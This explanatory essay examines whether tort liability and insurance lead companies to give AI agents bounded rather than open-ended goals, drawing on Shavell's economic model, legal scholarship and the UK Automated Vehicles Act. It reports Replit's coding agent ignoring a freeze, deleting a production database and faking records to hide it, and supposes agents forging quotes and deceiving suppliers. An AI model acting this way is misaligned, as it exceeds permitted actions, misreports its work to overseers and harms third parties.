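# Whether liability and insurance push companies towards bounded AI agents

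## Bounded and open-ended agents, and who pays when they cause harm

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out with little or no human supervision. It may place orders, move money or rewrite software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, uses roughly this definition. When an agent harms somebody outside the company that runs it, tort law, under which injured people claim compensation from those responsible, determines who pays. Companies buy liability insurance against such claims. Tort law and insurance both put a price on harm, but people disagree about whether that price steers companies towards agents with limited goals or just makes all agents slightly more expensive.

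A manufacturer that suspects it pays its suppliers too much could tell an agent to "reconcile these 400 invoices and stop". The agent would compare each invoice with the purchase order, flag the overcharges and finish. The company could instead tell the agent to "reduce our supplier costs". The agent might begin with the same 400 invoices, but the instruction sets no stopping point. It could go on to renegotiate contracts, play one supplier off against another, delay payments or move orders to a cheaper factory abroad, and after each saving it could look for another.

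The invoice instruction has a defined scope (400 documents), a sufficient level of success (every invoice matched or flagged) and a stopping point. An agent with such a goal is a *bounded agent*. An *open-ended agent* pursues a goal with no natural end or ceiling and chooses its own intermediate steps. The two differ in their *goal structure*, which is what the agent is trying to achieve and when it counts as done.

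### Limits on the goal, on permissions and on approval

A manager who says an agent is tightly limited could mean that its goal is narrow, that its *permissions* are narrow, or that a person must approve certain actions before they take effect. Permissions are the tools, data, accounts and money that the agent is technically able to use.

An agent can easily have one of these limits without the others. An invoice agent might have access to the company's bank account and pay every matched invoice without anybody checking, so that only its goal is tightly limited. A supplier-cost agent might have read-only access to the accounts and only make suggestions to the purchasing manager. Its goal is open-ended, but most suppliers would probably feel safer dealing with the company that runs it than with the one that runs the invoice agent.

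An accident at the software company Replit shows that a verbal limit on an agent can fail without a technical limit to enforce it. According to Trout and colleagues, a user had told Replit's coding agent to freeze all changes. The agent then deleted a production database and faked about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. The instruction was clear, but the agent evidently still had the access it needed to make changes.

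Rules about permissions, for their part, can ignore the goal entirely. Trout and colleagues cite as good practice a "rule of two", under which an agent should have permission for at most two of the following:

- processing input from untrusted sources
- reading non-public data
- communicating externally or making material changes internally

The supplier-cost agent would break this rule if it read suppliers' emails, saw confidential prices and sent out offers. But the invoice agent could break it too, since invoices arrive from outside, the ledger is private, and posting a correction changes the company's books.

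*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents separately by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarises efficacy as the ability to interact directly with the environment, which is close to what permissions control. Goal complexity is the ability to form and pursue sophisticated goals, break them into subgoals and adapt over long periods. It differs from goal structure, which concerns what somebody has asked the agent to do rather than what it can do. An agent with the highest goal complexity can still be given a bounded task, such as processing 400 invoices. A company therefore largely chooses how open-ended an agent's goal is each time it writes an instruction.

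Insurers have begun to make similar distinctions. Trout and colleagues think an insurer should ask a company, among other things, whether its agent recommends actions or executes them, how much human oversight there is, how the company has configured access, and "how open-ended is the use case". The last question is the closest to one about goal structure, although an insurer could also take it to be about the range of tasks.

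### Four grounds for making somebody pay

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) sets out four grounds on which American courts might award damages for harm caused by an AI agent.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the people who built or ran the agent were careless, and that their carelessness caused the harm. If they did everything a reasonable company would have done, the victim bears the loss.

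Under *strict liability*, the person who created a danger pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are rubble from a blasting site that hits a passer-by and a pet tiger that mauls a neighbour. American courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, roughly those that are uncommon and remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil and colleagues judged in November 2024 that most courts would not extend it to AI agents without some "major forcing event", but that companies would be unwise to rule it out.

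*Product liability* makes commercial sellers pay for injuries caused by defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. Courts judge design and warnings by tests of reasonableness that resemble negligence, although lawyers usually describe the regime as strict. The claim is against the seller of the agent, not a company that merely uses it. It also requires the agent to be a product, so a developer that offers its agent as a service may largely avoid this liability.

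Under the legal doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them faultlessly. If a human purchasing manager who was told to cut supplier costs deceives a supplier to get a discount, the company will generally be liable because the deception furthered its business, even if the company didn't want it. The employer escapes liability only if the employee departs substantially from the job, which courts call a "frolic". Weil and colleagues reason that a similar line could apply to AI agents. An agent that pursues its assigned goal by means its principal would disapprove of is probably still within the scope of the job, while one that starts to pursue some other goal probably is not.

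No court had accepted this extension to AI agents when Weil and colleagues wrote, and American agency law is an obstacle to it. An employer is liable for torts that its employees commit, but the law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, incapable of committing a tort. A company that gives the purchasing manager's job to an AI agent may therefore go from being liable without fault to being liable only if a claimant can prove carelessness.

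Suppliers face a further difficulty because most of the harm a supplier-cost agent might do them would be financial, while Weil and colleagues define the duty in negligence by reference to physical injury. Victims of purely financial loss often have to rely on their contract or on the law of misrepresentation. They sometimes win, as when Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. That chatbot only answered customers' questions, so the case also shows that bounded agents can cause harm.

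### Developers, deployers and users

Someone harmed by an AI agent might sue any of several parties. The *developer* trains the model or builds the agent. Often one firm supplies a general-purpose model and another turns it into, say, a purchasing assistant. The *deployer* puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions. The *user* is the individual who gives it instructions, and may be an employee or customer of the deployer.

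Who pays depends partly on what went wrong. If an agent is not good enough for the job, or pursues something other than what its user wanted, Weil and colleagues expect liability to fall mostly on developers and providers, though a user who knew or should have known of the agent's limits may share it. If somebody deliberately uses an agent to do harm, that person is liable but may not have the money to pay.

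How liability is divided between developers and deployers matters a good deal for whether agents get bounded goals, because the deployer normally chooses between a bounded task such as "reconcile these 400 invoices" and an open-ended one such as "reduce our supplier costs". Deployer liability affects that choice directly, while developer liability affects it only through what the developer does in response. The developer might ship agents that require a stopping point, charge more for agents that don't, or shift the cost back to the deployer by contract.

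Liability could even push companies towards open-ended agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts look at how a person and an agent shared the planning of a task. In one of its cases, the developer is liable because the arrangement resembles hiring an independent contractor. If courts applied the same reasoning to businesses, a deployer might shed liability by giving the agent an open-ended instruction and leaving all the planning to it.

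Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that the injured party may be the deployer or someone with no control over the agent's use. A company whose agent wrecks the company's own database bears the loss, so it already has a reason to be careful. Tort law matters most when the loss falls on others, such as a supplier who goes unpaid.

### How liability insurance works

A company that buys liability insurance pays a *premium*, usually yearly. In return, the insurer pays the damages the company owes to outsiders, and typically its legal defence costs, up to a maximum called the *limit*. If the manufacturer has a limit of $5 million and a court orders it to pay a supplier $7 million, the insurer pays $5 million and the manufacturer pays the remaining $2 million.

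An *exclusion* removes a class of loss from the policy. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes generative AI from their general business liability policies. *Conditions of cover* are things the company must do, or must have described truthfully, for the insurer to pay. Trout and colleagues give an example from cyber insurance, where a security certificate that has lapsed, or that the policyholder misrepresented, can lead to a dispute about whether the insurer owes anything. An insurer of AI agents could similarly require that a person approve every payment above a certain sum. *Underwriting* is deciding whether to take on a risk, at what price and on what conditions.

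Insurance might strengthen the effect of liability on a company's choices. A lawsuit is a remote possibility that someone else may have to deal with in five years, but the premium is in this year's budget. A manager will notice if the quote for the supplier-cost agent is clearly higher than the quote for the invoice agent. But insurance can also weaken the effect, since a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. And if the premium is the same for both agents, it gives the company no reason to prefer either. The present situation is close to this. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in *silent coverage*, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers have not priced the agent or its goal into these policies.

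### From a harmed supplier to a different instruction

Advocates of liability often expect it to produce a "race to the top" in AI safety, as *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* puts it, while granting that they have a point. The idea that liability and insurance favour bounded agents in particular is more specific, and it holds only if each of the following does:

1. An agent harms somebody outside the company that runs it.
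2. The victim can bring a claim. A supplier has to know that it lost the contract through some wrong and not through ordinary competition, and has to know whom to sue.
3. The claim succeeds, on one of the grounds above or under a contract or statute.
4. The defendant can pay, from its own assets or through insurance. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot *judgment-proof*.
5. The resulting cost, in damages and premiums together, is higher for an open-ended agent than for a bounded one.
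6. The difference is large enough to change the choice, given whatever extra profit the open-ended agent brings in.

If victims cannot sue, or lose, or win against a company that cannot pay, deployers have little to fear from the law whether they give an agent the invoice task or the supplier-cost task. But even a legal system that compensated every victim in full might not change which goal companies choose. It would make agents more expensive, and companies might run fewer of them without having any particular reason to prefer the invoice task.

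Even if open-ended agents do cost more, companies might not give them bounded goals. A manufacturer whose agent for cutting supplier costs is expensive to insure can keep the agent's instruction but take away its power to sign contracts, or have the purchasing manager approve each offer. Either step lowers the expected damages and may cost less than giving up the search for savings. Liability would then have made the agent safer but left its goal open-ended. This seems to be the weakest point in the hypothesis as usually stated, since people tend to group tighter permissions and bounded goals together as caution.

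There are four main views on how the law should handle harm caused by AI. Weil favours strict liability for the most dangerous AI, and *Acting with AI* names two other scholars, Vladeck and Morgan, who would rely on strict or product liability instead of an inquiry into fault. Herbosch thinks existing negligence and product liability law can cope with AI agents after some targeted refinements. Trout and colleagues look to insurers to price agents, inspect them and set standards for them; their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of the standards that the paper compares. The fourth view favours rules set in advance. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that tort law largely governs advanced AI for now, but finds it inadequate and in some respects perverse, and wants public bodies or neutral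 experts to have the power to investigate and mitigate risks beforehand. An earlier article he co-wrote, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), took a milder position, giving tort law an important but subsidiary role as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied to that article in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing for the position in the title. The camps overlap, as both Weil and Anderljung are among the many co-authors of the insurance paper, though it states that authorship does not imply agreement with all of its claims.

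## The case for strict liability: charging deployers for the autonomy they grant

A manufacturer might run its supplier-cost agent carefully, with sensible permissions and a trained manager watching, and the agent might still harm a supplier. Strict liability makes the manufacturer bear that loss, whereas negligence leaves it with the supplier. Supporters of strict liability think that bearing such losses would lead companies to ask whether they need an open-ended agent. Their reasoning comes from an economic model of accidents that is more than forty years old.

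### Care and activity level

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished two ways a driver can reduce harm to pedestrians. The driver can take more care on each trip, for instance by slowing down, or drive less. How much someone drives, blasts or manufactures is their *activity level*.

Negligence and strict liability both give a rational driver a reason to take care. Under negligence, a driver who falls short of the legal standard pays for any accident that results, so meeting the standard is usually cheaper. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, and so takes any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But careful drivers have accidents too. Under negligence they owe nothing for these, and so have no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability they would pay for them, and so would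 skip any trip worth less to them than its expected accident costs.

*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) gives the example of a driver for whom driving carefully costs $50 a trip. A careful trip still causes $70 of expected harm to pedestrians (the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage), so it is worth making only if the driver gains more than $120 from it. Strict liability makes the driver bear the full $120, whereas under negligence a careful driver bears only $50 and will therefore make a trip that is worth only $80.

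The 1980 model states this more generally. Let *x* be the level of care and *y* the activity level. Let *a(x, y)* be what the activity is worth to the person doing it, after the cost of care, and let *l(x)* be the expected harm to others from each unit of activity. Society's net gain is then

*W = a(x, y) − y · l(x)*

A strictly liable person who takes care *x* and chooses activity level *y* receives *a(x, y)* and pays *y · l(x)*, so whatever is best for them is also best for society. Under negligence, somebody who meets the legal standard of care, *d*, receives *a(d, y)* and pays no damages. They increase *y* until one more unit is worth nothing to them, but that last unit still causes harm of *l(d)*, so they do more of the activity than is best for society. Courts can reduce this excess, though not eliminate it, by demanding more care than would otherwise be justified, because the extra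 care lowers the harm per unit and makes the activity less attractive.

When the injurer is a business, the liability rule affects how much it sells by changing its prices. Shavell supposes that the drivers are taxi drivers in a competitive market. If they take due care under a negligence rule, their fares don't include the cost of pedestrians' injuries, so passengers take too many taxis. By the same logic, a manufacturer whose agent harms suppliers despite due care can sell its products too cheaply, and will sell too many of them.

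The model assumes that people are indifferent to risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. Even then, strict liability is clearly better only where victims' behaviour doesn't affect the risk. Where it does, strict liability has a matching defect, because a pedestrian who will be fully compensated has no financial reason to walk less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives, so the choice depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. He thinks this helps to explain why courts impose strict liability for wild animals and "ultrahazardous" activities, since the owner of a tiger is doing something distinctive and risky while the neighbours are going about their ordinary lives.

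A supplier that sells parts and sends invoices seems to be in much the same position as the neighbours, since it does little that it ought to cut back on. The argument is weaker for people who seek out a company's agent and try to talk it into a discount. But Shavell's version of strict liability keeps a defence against careless victims, so these people might recover nothing.

### Autonomy as an activity level

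It isn't obvious that Shavell's model applies to a company that gives its agent an open-ended goal, because his activity level is a count of miles driven or sites blasted, and the company may be running only one agent. But Shavell notes that his results don't depend on harm rising in proportion to activity. He also says the only relevant feature of the activity level is that courts leave it out of the standard of care. Anything else they leave out has the same effect. One of his examples is research into safety technology. If courts never fault a firm for doing too little of it, a negligence rule gives the firm no reason to do enough.

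Autonomy therefore counts as an activity level if courts examine how carefully a deployer configured and supervised its agent, but not whether it needed to give the agent so much freedom. Ramakrishnan denies that courts are limited in this way, but we will assume for now that they are.

A hypothetical manufacturer can run its purchasing agent at three scopes: with a person approving each action, with a fixed task, or with an open-ended goal. The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars a year. The manufacturer takes due care at every scope, so the harm figures include only harm that due care does not prevent.

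| Scope | Worth to deployer | Expected harm to others | Deployer's net under negligence | Deployer's net under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action approved | 100 | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| Fixed task | 160 | 20 | 160 | 140 |
| Open-ended goal | 180 | 60 | 180 | 120 |

Under negligence, the manufacturer picks the open-ended goal and keeps 180, while other people bear 60 of harm. Under strict liability, it picks the fixed task, which is also best for everyone taken together, because the open-ended goal would bring the manufacturer another 20 but cause another 40 of harm. It still wouldn't pick the safest scope, approval of each action, because that would prevent another 15 of harm but lose 60 in value.

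The result depends on how much of the harm the manufacturer expects to pay for. If it expects to pay a share *s*, the open-ended goal nets 180 − 60*s* and the fixed task nets 160 − 20*s*. These are equal when *s* is one half, so if victims recover less than half of their losses, the manufacturer goes back to the open-ended goal even under strict liability. Suppliers may recover less than that, because they have to discover that an agent wronged them before they can claim anything.

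The example also leaves out the option of keeping the open-ended goal but having the purchasing manager approve every contract. Suppose this is worth 170 and causes 25 of harm. It then nets 145 under strict liability, more than the fixed task. The fixed task wins in the table partly because the table compares only three options. Nothing in Shavell's theory favours a bounded goal over tighter permissions or more approvals.

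Shavell's later article adds a second advantage of strict liability, which doesn't depend on calling autonomy an activity. Courts can judge only some kinds of care. They may not know that a precaution exists, what it costs, or whether the defendant took it. Shavell gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep the crane because it knows a claimant would struggle to prove the firm needed a newer one. Under strict liability, it would replace the crane if the expected savings in damages exceeded the price of a new one. Apart from causation, the court would need to know only how much harm the crane had done.

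A deployer's choice of instruction could easily be one of these unexamined precautions. At a trial about a missing payment, the court might never ask whether a manager wrote "match these 400 invoices" or "keep our payables as low as you can". Under strict liability that wouldn't matter, because the manager would already have had a reason to choose the safer wording. Shavell quotes the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who suggested in 1881 that the surest way to get care might be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken". The person who makes that decision about an AI agent's goal normally works for the deployer.

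### Failures that no known precaution would prevent

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applies the distinction between care and activity to advanced AI in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. Weil argues that a negligence case depends on whether the defendant could have taken further precautions at a reasonable cost. He says some failures of advanced AI come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If nobody knows of a precaution that would have prevented such a failure, the claimant can't name one that the defendant should have taken, and the claim fails.

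Suppose the supplier-cost agent forges quotes from rival suppliers to win a discount. No agent of its kind has done this before, and no available test would have revealed that it might. The manufacturer configured, tested and monitored the agent as well as anyone could. On Weil's account, a supplier who sued for negligence would lose.

The manufacturer could still have reduced the danger by giving the agent only the 400 invoices, even without foreseeing the forged quotes. It needed only a rough idea that agents which choose their own steps cause more unexpected harm, and a reason to care about harm to others. Strict liability would supply that reason. This extends Weil's argument, since he is mainly concerned with the companies that develop frontier AI and not with the instructions their customers write. But it seems to be the best link between his argument and bounded agents, because when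 there is no known way to make an agent behave better, the main way left to reduce the harm is to give it less to do.

How much this matters depends on how many failures no known precaution would have prevented. The Replit database deletion doesn't look like one of them, because a claimant could argue that it was careless to leave the agent with the access it had. Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's premise, arguing that courts can find it careless to carry on an activity at all if too much risk remains.

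Weil's proposals go back several years. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his main law review article, identifies two shortcomings of current law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages. According to the summary, strict liability is feasible, but only if courts or legislatures act. Ramakrishnan also cites Weil's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in 2027, for the idea that the law might treat general-purpose models more strictly than single-purpose ones.

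Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses legislation that would credibly announce strict liability before the first case in which it might be appropriate. The timing matters because a deployer chooses its agent's scope before any harm happens. If a court first imposes strict liability years later, the victim receives compensation, but the ruling can't have influenced the deployer's choice unless the deployer expected it. Companies that expect courts to keep applying negligence will behave as the negligence column of the table describes.

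### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts could in principle impose strict liability on AI without new legislation, because they already impose it on activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for this approach, comparing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste.

The usual statement of the doctrine is in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow. There, the doctrine applies only if an activity poses a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care, and is not "of common usage".

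The requirement of physical harm excludes most of the harm a purchasing agent could do to a supplier. An agent that controls a chemical plant or could break into a hospital's computers would be a better candidate for strict liability. This seriously limits the doctrine as a way to get bounded agents into ordinary offices.

The other obstacle to strict liability is common usage. According to Shavell, the *Restatement* treats an activity as common if a large fraction of the people in a community do it, as with driving. An activity can also be common if its effects are widespread, even if only one company carries it out. Transmitting gas can count as common, for example, because the pipes run under the whole town. Courts have found it common to operate a dam, irrigate crops, store petroleum, transport hazardous substances and display fireworks. If most companies come to run AI agents, it will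 be hard to convince a judge that running one is uncommon. Ramakrishnan expects the same difficulty even for models with highly dangerous capabilities, as more developers in more countries become able to build them.

Shavell thinks the requirement that an activity be uncommon is a mistake. Suppose one person in a town does something dangerous, and strict liability would usefully restrain them. If a thousand neighbours start doing the same thing, the case for restraining each of them is as good as before and the total harm is far larger, yet the law now exempts them all. He traces the requirement to the first *Restatement* of 1938 and argues that its advisers made the rule up rather than finding it in earlier cases, perhaps because it was a convenient way to limit strict liability. The exemption would be especially awkward for AI agents, because strict liability might apply to the first few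 companies to use them and lapse once everybody did.

He also found no other country that limits strict liability in this way. The English doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir burst through an old mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. English courts require that the defendant put the land to a "non-natural" use, but they take this mainly to mean a use that creates an unusually high risk. In Germany, strict liability is essentially a matter for the legislature. Common usage is therefore an obstacle to strict liability for AI agents only in the United States, though other countries have their own restrictions.

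An American court might avoid this obstacle by describing the activity more narrowly. Running an AI agent may become common while giving an agent an open-ended goal and control of dangerous machinery does not. Courts have some room to do this, since they have found pesticide spraying common in some cases and uncommon in others. A narrow description would also tie strict liability to the choice of an open-ended goal, so a company could avoid it by giving its agent a bounded task. But the court would have to distinguish open-ended goals from bounded ones, and no court seems to have tried.

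The doctrine favours claims against deployers over claims against developers. Ramakrishnan reports that courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous items, as opposed to those who use them. Under the *Restatement*'s reasoning, selling a gun isn't dangerous in itself, but misusing it is. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon courts likewise required the danger to come from the activity itself rather than from improper use. A developer that sells a general-purpose agent can therefore argue that it is only a seller, but that argument isn't open to a deployer that lets the agent act autonomously in a chemical plant.

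### Benefits that the deployer doesn't collect

Ramakrishnan argues that courts and legislatures shouldn't, as a general rule, extend strict liability to AI agents, even if they could. A strictly liable company pays for all the harm it does to other people but is rarely paid for all the good it does them, so it will do too little of anything that benefits the public.

This can reverse the result of the example. Suppose the open-ended agent also produces 30 of benefit for people who never pay the manufacturer, perhaps because it discovers a cheaper process that other firms copy. Society's net gain from the open-ended goal is now 180 + 30 − 60 = 150, more than the 140 from the fixed task. The manufacturer doesn't receive the extra 30, so under strict liability it still compares 120 with 140 and picks the fixed task. Under negligence it picks the open-ended goal, which is now better for society.

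Ramakrishnan's own examples are mostly about developers. If a developer is liable whenever somebody harms themselves using its model's answer about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, it may train the model to refuse such questions far more often than is good for the public. A chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis will sometimes suggest a plausible but wrong illness. Strict liability for every such mistake would discourage companies from offering a tool that might save many lives. He thinks the problem is worse for general-purpose models than for specialised ones, because the benefits of general-purpose models spread as widely as those of computers or the internet.

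An English judge answered this objection in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), saying that if the profits from a dangerous machine won't cover the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that markets don't reward everything valuable. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production, even though vaccines are plainly worth having.

Shavell and Weil would instead pay for the benefits separately. Shavell argues that when an activity helps outsiders, the right response in principle is strict liability combined with a subsidy. Weil suggests grants, tax credits or prizes for AI development that produces public benefits. In the example, a government could pay the manufacturer 30 for running the open-ended agent. The manufacturer's net would rise from 120 to 150, and it would make the better choice while still paying for all the harm it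 caused.

According to Ramakrishnan, the subsidy is difficult because it would have to reward particular uses. A general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about the medicine question, because the developer would receive the money however the model answered. The same is true of deployers. If the government paid 30 to every company that ran an AI agent, the manufacturer would net 125, 170 or 150 from the three scopes and would still pick the fixed task. A subsidy for open-ended agents alone would lead it to pick the open-ended agent instead. But a second manufacturer, whose open-ended agent brought no public benefit, would make the same switch, and the value to society would fall from 140 to 120. To avoid this, officials would have to work out in advance which agents will help outsiders and by how much. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would enact such a scheme soon, or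 that anybody could run it well. Until one exists, he thinks judges should treat the lack of a subsidy as a reason not to impose strict liability.

Ramakrishnan is probably right that nobody could target the subsidies precisely. But it doesn't follow that strict liability without subsidies is worse than negligence, under which careful deployers pay nothing. In the example, strict liability results in a mistake costing 10 for each manufacturer whose open-ended agent has the public benefit, and negligence results in a mistake costing 20 for each manufacturer whose agent doesn't. Negligence is therefore better only if more than two thirds of the manufacturers have agents with the public benefit. The example's figures are invented, and real ones could favour either rule, so the objection depends on how common and how large the public benefits are. Ramakrishnan gives examples of these benefits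 but no measurements.

The objection may also be weaker for deployers than for developers. The developer of a general-purpose model collects only a small part of the value that millions of users get from it, whereas a manufacturer that deploys an agent to cut its supplier costs keeps much of the saving. And public benefit can change the choice of goal only if the open-ended goal produces more of it than the fixed task does. The difference would have to exceed 20 before society preferred the open-ended goal. An agent that searches freely for new medicines might well produce that much extra benefit, but one that searches freely for cheaper packaging probably wouldn't.

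### Strict liability for some agents only

Much recent writing on the subject rejects a single rule for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls across-the-board strict liability a "siren song", but says its appeal is understandable because it can be hard to show that a self-driving car was careless or that a neural network was defective. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the application and the kind of harm.

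A narrower rule would meet part of Ramakrishnan's objection. If strict liability covered only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, it wouldn't discourage a company from letting an agent send emails efficiently. But he doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack power stations by itself might count as abnormally dangerous, but the answer is less clear for one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated software, or only in simple software. He thinks these differences are matters of degree, and that a judge who tried to classify such models would end up weighing risks against benefits, as courts already do in negligence cases.

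A rule that covered only open-ended agents would have much the same problem. "Reconcile these 400 invoices" is clearly bounded and "reduce our supplier costs" clearly isn't, but "reduce our packaging costs by 5% this year" has a target and a deadline while leaving the means entirely open. Under a general rule of strict liability, the court would look only at the harm and wouldn't have to classify the task. Limiting the rule to open-ended agents would bring back much of the inquiry that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

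In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) proposes deciding when strict liability should apply by looking at the risk that remains after care. He considers what kind of risk it is, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He thinks an AI financial adviser shouldn't be strictly liable for its clients' losses, because they come from market movements that hit many clients at once and that the adviser can't control. Deployers, by contrast, look suitable for strict liability on this test, since they can reduce the risk by giving the agent a smaller task. But Logue's framework, like the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, is about physical harm, so it wouldn't help a supplier whose only loss was money.

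## Liability rules graded by how autonomous the agent is

A legislature could impose strict liability for the most autonomous agents and keep negligence for the rest. Judges would then not have to decide which kinds of AI are abnormally dangerous, and a company would know which rule applied to an agent before choosing that agent.

### Safe harbours for weak, narrow or passive systems

Anthony Aguirre proposed a rule of this kind in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He wants legislation to declare that creating and operating such a system is abnormally dangerous. The companies responsible would be strictly liable for any harm it did, and a victim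 could recover the full amount from any one of them. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

A company could return to ordinary fault-based liability through any one of five safe harbours:

- The system uses little computing power, at least ten times less than the legal caps that Aguirre also proposes.
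- It is "weak", meaning roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is "narrow", with a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that its developer specifically designed and trained it for.
- It is "passive", so that even after modest modification it can do very little without direct human involvement and control.
- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

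To claim a safe harbour, the developer would prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system qualifies, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it. For the first safe harbour, credible estimates of computing power would be enough. Aguirre classes self-driving cars as narrow systems, so they would keep their present liability rules even though they are autonomous. He hopes companies will respond by building limited tools, and will not combine all three properties until they can control the result.

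These tests apply to the system as its developer built it, and they correspond only loosely to whether its goal is bounded or open-ended. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent runs on a powerful general-purpose model. Telling it to reconcile 400 invoices and stop doesn't make it narrow, because its developer trained the model for far more than invoices. Having the purchasing manager approve every action probably doesn't make it passive either, since removing the approval step would be a modest modification. To qualify for either safe harbour, the manufacturer would have to switch to a different system, such as one built only to match invoices. But a program that only trades shares could count as narrow even if its instruction is to make as much money as possible. Aguirre's rule would therefore reward specialised systems, whose goals may or may not be bounded.

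His institute has since published a model bill that does not use autonomy to decide when strict liability applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would apply strict liability to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. It excludes narrow, single-task tools. Developers would be strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over twelve months. The bill would not cover smaller harms, such as an agent cheating a supplier out of a contract.

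### A scale of five levels

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a European policy brief based on a workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, proposes finer gradations than Aguirre's rule, applied largely through existing negligence law. It divides everyone involved into "developers", who build the model, the software around it or its other functions, and "users", who put it to work. The manufacturer in the purchasing example would be a user.

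An agent's level depends on whether its tasks are narrow or open-ended, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. Agents at levels 1 and 2 do narrowly defined tasks under substantial oversight, and their users carry most of the liability. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to the developers. A level 5 agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and its developers bear the greater share. Interface isn't entirely consistent about where this shift starts, because another passage treats users as "in charge" up to level 3 and moves liability away from them only at levels 4 and 5.

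In a negligence case, a court would use the agent's autonomy level to decide how much care to expect from the user and the developer. A user who picks the agent's domain, writes its instructions and can step in at any time ought to catch many of its mistakes. If the agent runs with almost no supervision, the court would expect more of the developer, such as monitoring tools and an emergency stop. The scale could also help legislators decide where strict liability should apply. Interface thinks agents at levels 1 to 3 are unlikely to be dangerous enough to justify strict liability, while those at level 5 might be. At level 4, it depends on built-in checks, such as limits on the websites an agent can use or a requirement that a person approve its transactions.

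Interface expects such a scale to change what developers build. If level 5 agents had to meet a higher standard of care, developers might prefer to sell level 3 or 4 agents with explicit control points. But somebody has to assign the levels first, and Interface acknowledges that measuring an agent's autonomy realistically is an open research problem.

### The British rules for self-driving vehicles

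The principle behind the scale comes from British law, which relieves the person in the driving seat of much of the responsibility for a car once it drives itself. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up the process in stages.

Before authorising any vehicle, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The principles have to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle must then pass a self-driving test. To pass, it must be able to drive itself safely and legally with nobody monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car might pass on motorways and fail in city centres, so the authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which it can drive itself. It also specifies whether the vehicle must have a "user-in-charge", the Act's term for a person in the vehicle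 who is in a position to take over.

Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The entity must be of good repute and financially sound. If the car breaks traffic law, the secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and the entity can face other sanctions, including financial penalties.

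Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives while it is driving itself. This immunity has several exceptions. If the car issues a "transition demand", asking the user to take over, the immunity normally ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. Users also lose it if they deliberately tamper with the equipment to make the car drive itself outside the authorised locations and circumstances. According to the Act's official notes, users must still insure the vehicle, secure its load and make sure that children wear seat belts. If a vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys and respond to problems.

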